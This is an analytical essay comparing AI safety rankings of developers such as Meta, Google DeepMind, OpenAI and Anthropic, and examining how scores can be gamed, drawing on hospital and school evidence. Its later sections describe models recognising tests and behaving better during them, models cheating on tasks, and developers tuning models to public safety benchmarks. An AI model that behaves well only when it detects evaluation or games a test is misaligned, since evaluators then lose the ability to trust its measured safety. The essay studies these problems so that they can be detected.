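SaferAI scores companies on four equally weighted dimensions and puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta leads by 23% to 22% on identifying risks, 27% to 21% on analysing them and 15% to 12% on governance. Google DeepMind leads by 27% to 20% on treating risks. The averages are 21.25% and 20.5%, which is close to a tie. Raising Google DeepMind's score on two of the 65 criteria from 25% to 50% would close the gap, if those criteria had average weight.

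Meta led because its commitments were explicit. Its framework describes specific threat scenarios, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help, and the capabilities that would make each one possible. That earned Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest score of any company. Meta also made more detailed commitments to monitor its models after release. Google DeepMind lost points for wording that left it discretion, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

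AI Lab Watch considered a much wider range of evidence. In July 2025, it scored Google DeepMind at 21% and Meta at 5%. (Stelling and colleagues cite 20% and 5%.) The last column below shows the difference in each category multiplied by that category's weight.

| AI Lab Watch category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
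| Preventing risks from scheming | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |

(Scheming is when a model pretends to share its developer's aims and undermines safety measures in order to gain power.)

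Two categories, risk assessment and safety research, account for 11.5 of the 16.4 points. Risk assessment mainly covers whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and safety research mainly covers whether it publishes useful research and helps outside researchers. SaferAI gives no credit for past tests or published papers, so most of this disagreement comes from differences in what the rankings cover.

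Stelling and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their focus on explicit commitments, whereas the other ratings include research output and model cards. In their view, the assessments "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different aspects of safety practice.

The SaferAI and AI Lab Watch scores could both be right if Meta made slightly clearer promises than Google DeepMind but did much less testing and research. Someone who read both would know more than someone who read only one. The scores do conflict if a reader takes each as a measure of which company is safer, but SaferAI does not claim that its framework scores measure that.

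The description fits the Future of Life Institute less well. Its overall scores cover much more than frameworks, but its Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. If scope were the whole explanation, Meta should be level with Google DeepMind or slightly ahead in that domain. In July 2026, the institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The gap was larger in December 2025, when the grades were C+ and D+.

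According to the Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, the July 2025 edition included framework grades from SaferAI's own report. Google DeepMind and Meta both received a D+. Google DeepMind later extended its framework to cover harmful manipulation, which may explain part of its better grade in December. But Stelling and colleagues scored a version that already covered manipulation and still put Meta narrowly ahead.

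Both sets of assessors noticed some of the same strengths and faults. The Institute's reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling, as SaferAI had, but considered its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate and objected that the company had not disclosed its thresholds. They credited Google DeepMind with matching its security measures to levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, but criticised it for having no clear decision-maker and no audit.

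This is a real difference of opinion about similar documents. The reviewers may have measured differently, judging Google DeepMind's commitments to be stronger than SaferAI did, or weighted differently, caring more about security and less about threat scenarios. Readers can't tell which from the Institute's single letter grade for the domain.

### Reversals within one index

Rankings can also disagree with their own earlier editions. Among the six companies that have appeared in all three editions of Stanford's transparency index, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023. In 2025, Meta ranked last and OpenAI second-last.

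| Company | 2023 score (place) | 2024 score (place) | 2025 score (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 (1) | 60 (2) | 31 (6) |
| OpenAI | 48 (2) | 49 (4) | 35 (5) |
| Google | 40 (3) | 47 (5) | 41 (3) |
| Anthropic | 36 (4) | 51 (3) | 46 (2) |
| AI21 Labs | 25 (5) | 75 (1) | 66 (1) |
| Amazon | 12 (6) | 41 (6) | 39 (4) |

The Stanford team used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, so new indicators cannot explain the changes between those years. OpenAI's score rose by a point in 2024, but it dropped two places because AI21 Labs and Anthropic improved much more. However, the team had changed how it collected evidence. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, and in 2024 they asked companies to write reports, which could include facts the companies had never published. About half of AI21 Labs' points came from newly disclosed information.

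For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the old 100 indicators unchanged. Another 36 were altered, split or merged versions of old indicators, and 55 were new. Some of the altered ones were stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do, even an incomplete one. It now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

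Each indicator is worth one point, so the nine unchanged indicators can account for at most nine points of a company's fall. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14, so at least 20 of Meta's lost points and five of OpenAI's came from indicators that were new or changed. A lower total on those indicators could mean that the company disclosed less, that the questions became harder, or that the new questions covered subjects on which it had never disclosed much.

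Some of the decline clearly happened because companies disclosed less, not because the indicators changed. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and stopped listing the kinds of behaviour it permits and restricts, which it had listed for Llama 2. In 2024 it disclosed the type and number of chips it used for training, but in 2025 it disclosed only the type and the total hours of use. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. It also published less about how it enforces its rules for users.

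The companies' relative positions are harder to explain. All six faced the same new questions, and Amazon lost only two points, so harder questions alone cannot explain Meta's much larger loss. The new questions may have suited some companies better than others. For example, a company that says a lot about its policies and little about its training data would gain from more questions about policies.

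Who wrote the reports does not explain why Meta and OpenAI fell behind Anthropic. Both companies wrote their own reports in 2024 and 2025, whereas Anthropic wrote its own only in 2024.

The published evidence therefore supports the claim that Meta and OpenAI became less open about several specific matters. It does not show how far they would have fallen under the 2024 indicators. To find out, someone would have to rescore the 2025 disclosures using those indicators.

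### When weights cannot change the order

Berg and colleagues found that weights caused little of the disagreement among sustainability ratings, but weights can still decide the order of two companies with different strengths. AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, by 21% to 17%, whereas SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both put OpenAI ahead. OpenAI's biggest advantage on AI Lab Watch was in sharing information about risks, where it scored 32% to Google DeepMind's 13%, but that category counted for 8% of the total. If it had counted for 23%, with the other weights reduced in proportion, the two companies would have tied. Stein-Perlman called his weights and scores for AI Lab Watch largely judgement calls.

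The order of SaferAI's top two companies also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33% because it scores higher on governance (49% to 35%) and slightly higher on treating risks. OpenAI does better on identifying and analysing risks. OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, instead of 25%, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally.

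For some pairs of companies, the choice of weights makes no difference. Dominance means that one organisation scores at least as high as another in every domain. The difference between two composite scores is a weighted sum of the differences in each domain:

- A's overall score − B's overall score = (weight of domain 1 × A's lead in domain 1) + (weight of domain 2 × A's lead in domain 2) + …

If A is never behind and no weight is negative, this sum cannot be negative, so B can at best tie.

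In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published letter grades for AI developers in six domains. In every domain, Anthropic did at least as well as OpenAI, OpenAI did at least as well as Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind did better than Meta. These four companies would therefore stay in the same order however the domains were weighted, apart from possible ties. For example, a reader who cares only about existential risk and one who cares only about whistleblowing would both rank Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

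However, companies with the same letter grade can have different scores. Three companies share a C+ in Risk Assessment, but OpenAI leads the domain, so Anthropic does not match or beat OpenAI in every domain on the unpublished decimal scores. The practical effect is small. A C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so OpenAI's lead must be less than 0.4. If the other five domains were weighted equally, Risk Assessment would need more than half of the total weight for that lead to put OpenAI first overall. Google DeepMind's position above Meta is more secure. Its letter grade is higher in every domain, so the decimal scores can't reverse the order in any of them.

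The lower places depend much more on which domains are included. The next table shows the unweighted average of each company's grades, converted to grade points, first for all six domains and then without Current Harms, which a reader interested only in catastrophic risks might reasonably leave out.

| Company | Average of six letters (place) | Average without Current Harms (place) | Published score (place) |
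|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 (1) | 2.52 (1) | 2.66 (1) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (2) | 2.12 (2) | 2.28 (2) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 (3) | 1.94 (3) | 2.01 (3) |
| Meta | 1.05 (4) | 1.12 (4) | 1.32 (4) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 (5) | 0.48 (6) | 0.87 (6) |
| Z.ai | 0.57 (6) | 0.34 (7) | 0.88 (5) |
| xAI | 0.45 (7) | 0.54 (5) | 0.65 (7) |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 (8) | 0.14 (8=) | 0.47 (8) |
| Mistral | 0.12 (9) | 0.14 (8=) | 0.33 (9) |

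Without the Current Harms domain, xAI rises from seventh place to fifth. Its remaining grades are D-, D, F, F and D, which average (0.7 + 1.0 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) ÷ 5 = 0.54. Alibaba Cloud's are F, D-, F, D- and D, which average 0.48. Z.ai does better than xAI in only one domain, Current Harms, where it has a C- and xAI has an F. Whether xAI ranks above Z.ai depends on whether the ranking counts harms such as sexual images of children made with Grok, or only preparations for larger disasters.

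Leaving out any other single domain would not change the order of the letter averages, except that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai would tie without Governance & Accountability. Giving all 37 indicators equal weight would also keep the order the same, although it would raise Information Sharing from 17% of the total to 27% and reduce Existential Safety from 17% to 11%.

Calculating from letter grades also loses detail that can change a ranking. Alibaba Cloud has the same letter grade as Z.ai or a better one in every domain, but Z.ai is 0.01 ahead in the Institute's published scores. Z.ai must therefore have a higher decimal score in at least one domain where the two companies share a letter. An F loses the most detail because it covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7.

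xAI's rise is uncertain for the same reason. The published overall scores imply that, without Current Harms, xAI would certainly finish fifth if its F in that domain stood for a score below about 0.3, but would stay seventh if the F stood for almost 0.7. The Institute could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the decimal scores behind the grades.

Stanford's index gives a company either one point or none for each indicator, so it has no such hidden decimals. In 2025, Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI did not, while OpenAI earned two that Anthropic did not, for its programme of rewards for reporting faults and its policy on deleting users' data. OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if those two indicators counted for more than the other 13 together. A modest change in the weights could put Amazon ahead of Google, because Google earned ten points that Amazon did not and Amazon earned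 eight that Google did not.

A company that leads another in every category of one ranking can still trail it in a ranking with a different scope or way of measuring. Google DeepMind beats Meta in all six of the Future of Life Institute's domains and all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories, so no reweighting of either ranking could put Meta ahead, as SaferAI does. Reweighting SaferAI's four dimensions couldn't reproduce AI Lab Watch's result either. Even if SaferAI counted only treating risks, Google DeepMind's best dimension relative to Meta, Google DeepMind would score only 1.35 times as high as Meta, compared with four times as high in AI Lab Watch.

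## Raising the score without raising safety

A developer can climb a ranking by becoming safer, or it can find some other way to raise its score. Gaming means raising a score by means that do not improve what the score stands for. Unlike the chance errors of reviewers and tests, it pushes scores in one direction, so a larger panel or a longer test does not average it out. Studies of hospitals, ambulance services, schools and universities describe five forms, some of them perfectly legal:

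- Moving effort: staff do more of what raters count and less of what they don't.
- Working to a threshold: staff concentrate on the cases just short of a pass mark.
- Choosing easier cases: the organisation turns away the people likely to spoil its results.
- Altering records: staff change how they describe or classify cases, while the cases stay the same.
- Cheating: somebody reports false results or supplies the answers to a test.

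Each form has a counterpart among AI developers, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Some are documented, meaning that somebody has shown a named company doing it. Others are plausible, because companies have the opportunity and indirect evidence suggests that they use it. For the rest, companies have the opportunity, but there is no evidence that they use it.

### Rewarding one task out of two

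Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explained how paying for good results can leave an employer worse off. An employee divides limited time among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If an extra hour on a measured task earns the employee more than an extra hour on an unmeasured one, the employee will shift time to the measured task, however important the other may be. In one of their examples, a bonus for test scores may lead teachers to neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. An employer who cannot measure an important task may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

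Suppose an AI company has 25 safety staff, who can either write public documents or build safeguards. Both kinds of work make the public safer, but each extra person adds less than the one before:

- value of documents = 3 × √(staff on documents)
- value of safeguards = 4 × √(staff on safeguards)

A rater sees only the documents, so the company's score equals their value.

| What the company maximises | Staff on documents | Staff on safeguards | Score | Total value |
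|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | 9 | 16 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Total value plus its score | 17.3 | 7.7 | 12.5 | 23.6 |
| Its score alone | 25 | 0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The more the company cares about its score, the better it looks and the less safety it produces.

The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the number of staff is fixed. If the ranking led the company in the second row to hire about three more people, total value would return to 25 even with the lopsided split. The other is that the two tasks compete for time. A company cannot write an honest report on a model's dangerous capabilities without testing for them, so rewarding the report also encourages the tests, while rewarding a general statement of principles encourages no other work.

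### Moving effort to what raters count

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects evidence on the targets that the British government set for the health service in England in the early 2000s. The government published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services, and managers whose organisations missed the targets could lose their jobs. One eye hospital met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

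The closest equivalent in AI is a commitment written to score well on the rubric. A policy team could follow SaferAI's published suggestions for improvement without involving any engineers. If firmer wording raised the scores on ten criteria of average weight from 25% to 50%, the overall score would rise by almost four percentage points. That would have moved Google DeepMind from fifth place to third.

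Changing "we may" to "we will" in a safety framework is an improvement if the company keeps the promise, and in California a company can now be fined for breaking its published framework. The change is gaming if the company doesn't intend to do anything differently. Companies have an obvious opportunity to game rankings this way, but nobody has shown one rewording its framework for a better SaferAI score with no intention of changing its practices, or moving people from safeguards to paperwork to rank higher.

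### Working to a threshold

A pass mark makes some improvements worth much more than others. When a school's rating depends on the share of pupils who pass, moving a pupil from just below the mark to just above it raises the rating, but a much larger improvement by a pupil who still fails does not.

Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied what happened in Chicago when the No Child Left Behind Act began to judge schools in this way in 2002. They predicted pupils' fifth-grade scores from their third-grade scores, based on the results of pupils who had taken the same tests before the Act applied. Under the Act, pupils in the middle of the range did better than predicted. The weakest fifth gained little or nothing, and the results for the strongest pupils were mixed. They found a similar pattern after Chicago introduced its own system of pass marks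 in the 1990s.

Yes-or-no indicators create the same incentive for AI companies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which introduced Stanford's ranking, acknowledged that a developer whose disclosure falls just short of earning a point scores the same on that indicator as one that discloses nothing. A company seeking points would finish its nearly adequate disclosures and skip the difficult subjects. Once it had earned a point, disclosing more for that indicator would not raise its score.

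In the 2025 index, the five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, these companies may be doing only enough to avoid ranking low. But companies of similar size with similar lawyers might get similar scores anyway.

Many safety frameworks require stronger safeguards once a model's dangerous capabilities pass a certain level. A company that wants to avoid the cost of those safeguards has a reason to test half-heartedly and report that its model is below that level. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, and there is no public evidence of a company doing it to improve its ranking.

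### Choosing easier cases

The best-known study of this form concerns the published death rates for heart bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. It compared how treatment and health changed in the two states after publication began with changes over the same years in states without such reports. It measured how ill patients were by how much hospital care each had needed in the previous year.

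The study followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon later operated. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but a heart attack is an emergency and patients usually go to the nearest hospital. Counting only operations would miss the patients surgeons turned away.

After the reports began, the chance that a heart attack patient would have bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%. The entire increase was among healthier patients. Sicker patients, those who had been in hospital during the previous year, were no more likely to have the operation. They also received fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a balloon, even though the reports did not cover that procedure. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 points from 9.4%, and their rate of repeat heart attacks by about 0.5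 points from 5.5%. Deaths among them also rose in one version of the analysis, but not in another. Average hospital spending rose by about 4%.

When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients selected for surgery, as most earlier studies had done, mortality appeared to fall, even though sicker heart attack patients were doing worse.

According to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, 66% of New York heart surgeons in one survey said they would be less likely to accept a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient with a torn aorta, whose operation the state's public reports did not cover. The review calls avoiding risky patients the most consistently documented side effect of public reporting.

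However, Duke University researchers, whose work California Healthline summarised in *CARDIAC CARE*, found no fall in elderly New Yorkers' access to bypass surgery. Their data ended in 1992, the year New York began to publish results for individual surgeons and Pennsylvania published its first report. The two findings are compatible, since the total number of operations can rise while surgeons become choosier about their patients. Dranove and colleagues also found that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. They still concluded that the reports did harm overall, at least in the short run.

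An AI company has several ways to influence what it is judged on. It could bar teenagers from its chatbot, which would reduce the incidents in its own record but might send the teenagers to a less careful competitor. It could decline to take part in a ranking, as Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia did when Stanford approached them for its 2025 ranking. Companies that write their own reports for Stanford also choose which model is assessed, in consultation with the researchers, who have acknowledged that a company might put forward its most transparent model rather than its most important one. There is no evidence that a company has made any of these choices to improve its place in a safety ranking.

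### Altering records

Because New York's statistical model predicts deaths from patients' recorded conditions, a hospital can improve its result by recording more illness. Suppose a hospital operates on 500 people, 15 of whom die, and the model predicts 15 deaths. If the state average is 3%, the hospital's adjusted death rate is also 3%. Staff then record lung disease in 50 more patients, and each diagnosis adds three percentage points to that patient's predicted risk. Expected deaths rise to 16.5 and the adjusted rate falls to 2.7%, although the same 15 people have died.

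The state's overall figures are consistent with a large effect of this kind. Between 1989 and 1992, the adjusted death rate fell by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%, while the unadjusted rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. Both can be true only if the average patient's predicted risk rose by about a third in those three years.

*Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld, 1995) found that the share of bypass patients whom hospitals recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% between 1989 and 1991. Recorded heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%, and recorded kidney failure from 0.4% to 2.8%. It is hard to believe the patients themselves changed so quickly. Dranove and colleagues measured illness using records of earlier hospital stays, which a surgeon could not rewrite, and their results suggest that bypass patients in the two reporting states became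 healthier relative to those elsewhere.

The fuller records may still have been honest. Before the reports, staff had little reason to note every condition, so some of the increase probably corrected earlier omissions. But fuller records would improve the adjusted rates whether or not they were honest, so the rates overstated how much surgery had improved.

Recorded response times in the English ambulance service are harder to explain innocently. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood report that in some areas, many recorded responses fell just under eight minutes and far fewer fell just over. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit. Services also classified calls very differently, counting anywhere from under 10% to over 50% as life-threatening.

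AI companies can also change a label or a promise without changing a model. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would have no system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a new model, because it was not a frontier model. If raters check for reports only on frontier models, a company can affect its own record by deciding which of its models count as frontier. When xAI removed thresholds that Grok 4 had already exceeded, it also removed a commitment it might have broken. These changes are documented, but it is only plausible that the companies made them to improve their rankings. Avoiding costs and legal liability is a stronger motive, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute marked several companies down for weakening their promises.

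### Cheating

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers in Chicago who gave pupils the answers or changed their answer sheets. They searched each classroom's test results from 1993 to 2000 for two signs. One was a sudden jump in scores that disappeared the following year, when the pupils had a different teacher. The other was an improbable pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving identical answers to a run of hard questions.

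A classroom without cheating may show either sign but should rarely show both. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year. Cheating became more common in low-achieving classrooms after Chicago began to hold back pupils with low scores and put failing schools on probation. In 2002, the city let the researchers retest 117 classrooms under supervision. Scores fell by more than a year's worth of progress in the classrooms they suspected, but largely held up in classrooms that had large gains without suspicious answers.

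A university can raise its place in a ranking by reporting inaccurate data about itself. Columbia University had reached second place in the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking when one of its mathematics professors, Michael Thaddeus (2022), published *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*. Columbia had told the magazine that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus counted classes in the university's public directory and put the figure between 63% and 67%. Columbia later gave a figure of 57% and admitted that it had used outdated or incorrect methods, but did not admit that it had intended to deceive. It fell to 18th place in the next edition.

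An AI company could cheat by giving false survey answers, which raters generally cannot check, or by training its models on the answers to a safety test. There is no evidence that any company has deliberately done either to improve a safety ranking. That is weak reassurance, because Columbia's figures were also accepted until an insider with the right skills checked them.

### Tuning to public tests

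Developers can prepare a model for a particular public test without breaking any rule. In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on Arena, a leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ranked model was a version Meta had tuned for conversation. The version released to the public came 32nd when it was tested the same way. Meta had described the ranked model as experimental, but a reader who saw only the ranking would have overestimated the public version.

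*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before that release. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best result benefits from luck. If 27 variants are equally good, their highest score will average about two standard errors above their true level.

Those cases document tuning for a capability leaderboard closely related to the safety rankings, but not for a safety benchmark. Tuning for one would be easy. A company could train a model to refuse the kinds of requests in a public test set, and the score would rise even if the model still answered the same requests when they were reworded. If the indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index had equal weight within each domain, a company that went from an F to an A on the index's four benchmarks would gain about 0.3 points overall, roughly the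 width of a letter band.

Contamination can also happen by accident, when test questions posted online end up in a model's training data. Stanford's 2025 index assesses whether developers measure and publish the overlap between their training data and their capability tests, and according to Wan and colleagues, none of the thirteen companies did so adequately. Tuning on safety benchmarks is therefore plausible, and outsiders can't rule it out from what the companies have published. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, which prevents developers from training on them directly.

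### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It can inflate any score based on a model's behaviour, because a model that detects a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Bevan and Hood describe a similar problem in English emergency departments. The government judged waiting times over a single week, and some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for that week.

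Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would have rated the test record as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. In system cards published in 2026 for their newest models, leading developers still report signs that models recognise tests, and at least one reports more signs than for its previous model. Most of these signs are remarks in a model's written reasoning, so developers could miss cases where a model notices a test without mentioning it.

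If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use, then:

- measured rate of misbehaviour = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose one model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. Its measured rate is 1%. A second model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks and never recognises a test, so its measured rate is 2%. The ranking would put the worse model first. In Gray Swan's results, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. If Fable recognised none of the tests, Astra would have to recognise about 80% of them for test recognition to explain the whole difference. Neither of these recognition rates is an estimate of how often the model actually recognises tests.

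Tests of resistance to misuse are less distorted by models that behave better when they detect a test. An attacker sends much the same requests as a tester, so a model that refuses whatever looks like a test will probably refuse the attacker too. The problem is worst for tests of what a model does on its own initiative, such as cheating on a task or deceiving the person who assigned it.

This could happen without anyone at the company intending it. Training that corrects bad behaviour mainly in artificial-looking situations could teach a model to behave well only in those situations. Models have been documented recognising some tests. It is plausible, but not established, that this has changed the order of companies in a ranking.

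### EleutherAI's objection to the transparency index

In its first index, Stanford's team warned that developers might raise their scores without becoming more transparent, so it advised readers to consider the index alongside other measures of companies' practices. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that releases open models, thought the warning inadequate. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), Nathan Lambert and three co-authors argued that the index turned transparency into a score to optimise and gave too much weight to things that companies could easily fix on paper. They had a stake in the results because they or their institutions had helped build BLOOM-Z, an open model whose score they considered far too low.

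They argued mainly that the index made transparency a "mostly pay-to-win game". A rich company could hire people to write something about each of the 100 indicators, whether or not anyone learned anything useful. It could use the index to find the best existing disclosure on each indicator, and copying them all would earn a score of 82. Small companies and independent researchers could not afford the staff and would fall behind.

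EleutherAI also objected to what earned points. By its count, only 3 of the 100 points were for access to a model's weights and training data, which lets outsiders check a developer's statements. OpenAI's GPT-4 received half the points for basic facts about the model and its methods, although in EleutherAI's view OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it built the model. EleutherAI also argued that writing about possible harms doesn't make a company transparent, just as handing out leaflets on firearm injuries doesn't make a gun manufacturer more open about its business.

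The Stanford team has since addressed some of these complaints, and Lambert was one of the outside reviewers of the 2025 indicators. Wan and colleagues concede that the looser definitions in earlier editions let companies earn points for useless disclosures, such as a statement that a language model can generate text. To get credit for evaluations that outsiders can reproduce, a company must now publish the code and prompts, not just say that the evaluations are reproducible. Of the thirteen companies, two did so for tests of capability, one for tests of risk, and none for tests of safeguards.

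Points could now be easier to earn because a developer that lacks a piece of information, such as the energy its cloud provider used, can receive the point by saying so and naming the provider. This is fairer to small companies that rent their computers, as EleutherAI had wanted, but the public still doesn't get the information.

The objection still applies to the basic structure. Releasing a model's weights still earns one point, the same as publishing an organisation chart. Only about eight of the 100 indicators for 2025 require a company to release something that outsiders can use or inspect, such as weights, training code, access to training data or the code behind an evaluation. A written statement is enough for nearly all the others.

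The results give mixed support to the "pay-to-win" prediction. Companies that prepared their own reports scored higher, which suggests that effort raises scores. But the richest companies did not come first, and two startups, Writer and AI21 Labs, came second and third, well ahead of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. Some of the extra points also reflected real disclosure. On 59% of the indicators about how companies build their models, only companies that wrote their own reports scored, often by supplying facts that no outsider could have found.

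IBM's score of 95 shows how hard it is to separate gaming from improvement. In 2025 the Stanford team gave companies an example answer for each indicator, and almost every IBM disclosure follows that format, so IBM was clearly writing to the rubric. But IBM also released code for training and running its model, which no other company did, and estimated that the model had cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. These disclosures gave readers new information, which is a real improvement on an index that claims only to measure disclosure. The score would mislead anyone who took it as evidence that IBM's models are safe.

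### What would prove that a developer had gamed a ranking

To prove that a company gamed a safety ranking, an investigator would have to show that the company's score rose, that what the score is meant to measure did not improve, and that something the company did caused the difference. A rise in the score after the rater publishes its criteria does not prove gaming, because a company that took the criteria seriously would also improve. A document that closely follows the rubric does not prove it either, since a new law may require the same wording.

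For a public benchmark, the strongest evidence would come from comparing scores on it with scores on new private questions of the same kind and difficulty. Suppose scores change as follows after the benchmark becomes part of a ranking.

| | Rise on the public benchmark | Rise on new private questions |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected company | 15 points | 2 points |
| Average of other companies | 5 points | 4 points |

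The suspected company gained 13 points more on the public questions than on the private ones, while its competitors gained one point more. Real improvement does not explain the 12-point difference. The method resembles that of Dranove and colleagues, who compared reporting states with others, and the new questions serve the same purpose as Chicago's supervised retests. But the result would not distinguish deliberate tuning from accidental contamination. That would require the company's training data, its internal messages or testimony from an employee.

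The way to test a written commitment is to check whether the company keeps it when it falls due. If a company gains points by promising an outside audit before every release and then releases models without one, its score has risen without the promised improvement in safety. A single lapse might be a mistake, but it would be much harder to find an innocent explanation if the company repeatedly made promises soon after a rater suggested them and then didn't change its practices.

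Investigators could check for evaluation awareness by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in a sample of real use, or by dampening the internal signals that accompany its recognition of a test and seeing whether it behaves worse. Either method could show that the score was too high, but not that the developer had planned it, unless the developer had trained the model to recognise tests or had known about the problem and presented the score without mentioning it.

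The statistical methods that exposed cheating in Chicago do not work for a ranking of nine or twelve companies. Jacob and Levitt could identify suspicious classrooms because they had thousands of ordinary ones for comparison, and inspectors could see ambulance times clustering below eight minutes because crews answered so many calls. With so few AI companies, an unusual score could be due to gaming, chance or real progress. Proof would require investigating one company at a time, as Thaddeus did at Columbia, using records that the company did not prepare for the rater.

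## Whether rankings change what organisations do

An organisation would game a ranking only if it cared about its place, and the same concern could lead it to make real improvements. Publication might prompt these in two main ways. Patients or parents may use the figures to pick better hospitals or schools, so the worse ones have to improve to win them back. Managers may also make improvements to protect their organisation's reputation, even if nobody goes elsewhere. The systematic review *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance* adds that figures can help by showing an organisation where it is weak. A rater could do that by sending each organisation its results privately.

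### How little patients and parents use the figures

Research by Chassin, cited in *Reputations count* (Bevan, Evans and Nuti, 2018), found that New York hospitals with unusually high or low death rates for heart patients neither lost nor gained market share when the state published those rates. Health insurers did not steer patients towards the better hospitals either. Even so, heart patients in New York City had about as good a chance to choose a hospital as patients ever get. They had many hospitals nearby, the state's reports consistently showed significant differences in death rates, and the press publicised them.

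A report on 24 hospitals in Wisconsin had just as little effect on which hospitals people chose. A group of large employers published it in 2001, inserted it in the Madison newspaper and sent copies to some employees' homes. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler surveyed local people for *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005). Of those who had seen or heard about the report, only 4% used it to choose or recommend a hospital in the first couple of months, and 10% did so within two years. Insurance claims for 2,234 hospital stays showed no shift towards the better-rated hospitals.

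Most doctors in that part of Wisconsin worked with a single hospital, so a patient who wanted to change hospitals usually had to change doctors too. In *Citizen perspectives on the use of publicly reported primary care performance information*, Canadians also described the lack of choice as a major barrier to using performance figures on family doctors.

The evidence on parents is less direct. Wales stopped publishing school league tables in 2001. *A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) found no systematic change afterwards in how pupils of different abilities and family incomes were spread among schools. If ambitious parents had relied heavily on the tables, losing them should have changed this spread somewhat. But parents could still ask their neighbours, and many schools went on publishing their own results.

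### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin report also allowed a test of the reputation route. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, compared the 24 hospitals in the public report with the state's other 98 general hospitals. They randomly assigned the 98 to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. The analysis excluded seven hospitals for lack of data.

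The clearest results were for maternity care, where the hospitals differed most. About nine months after publication, the researchers asked each hospital which of seven measures it was taking to improve maternity care. Two years after publication, they looked again at the hospitals whose patients had originally suffered more complications than expected.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
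|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of improvement measures (out of 7) | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Hospitals that began with worse results than expected | 8 | 15 | 12 |
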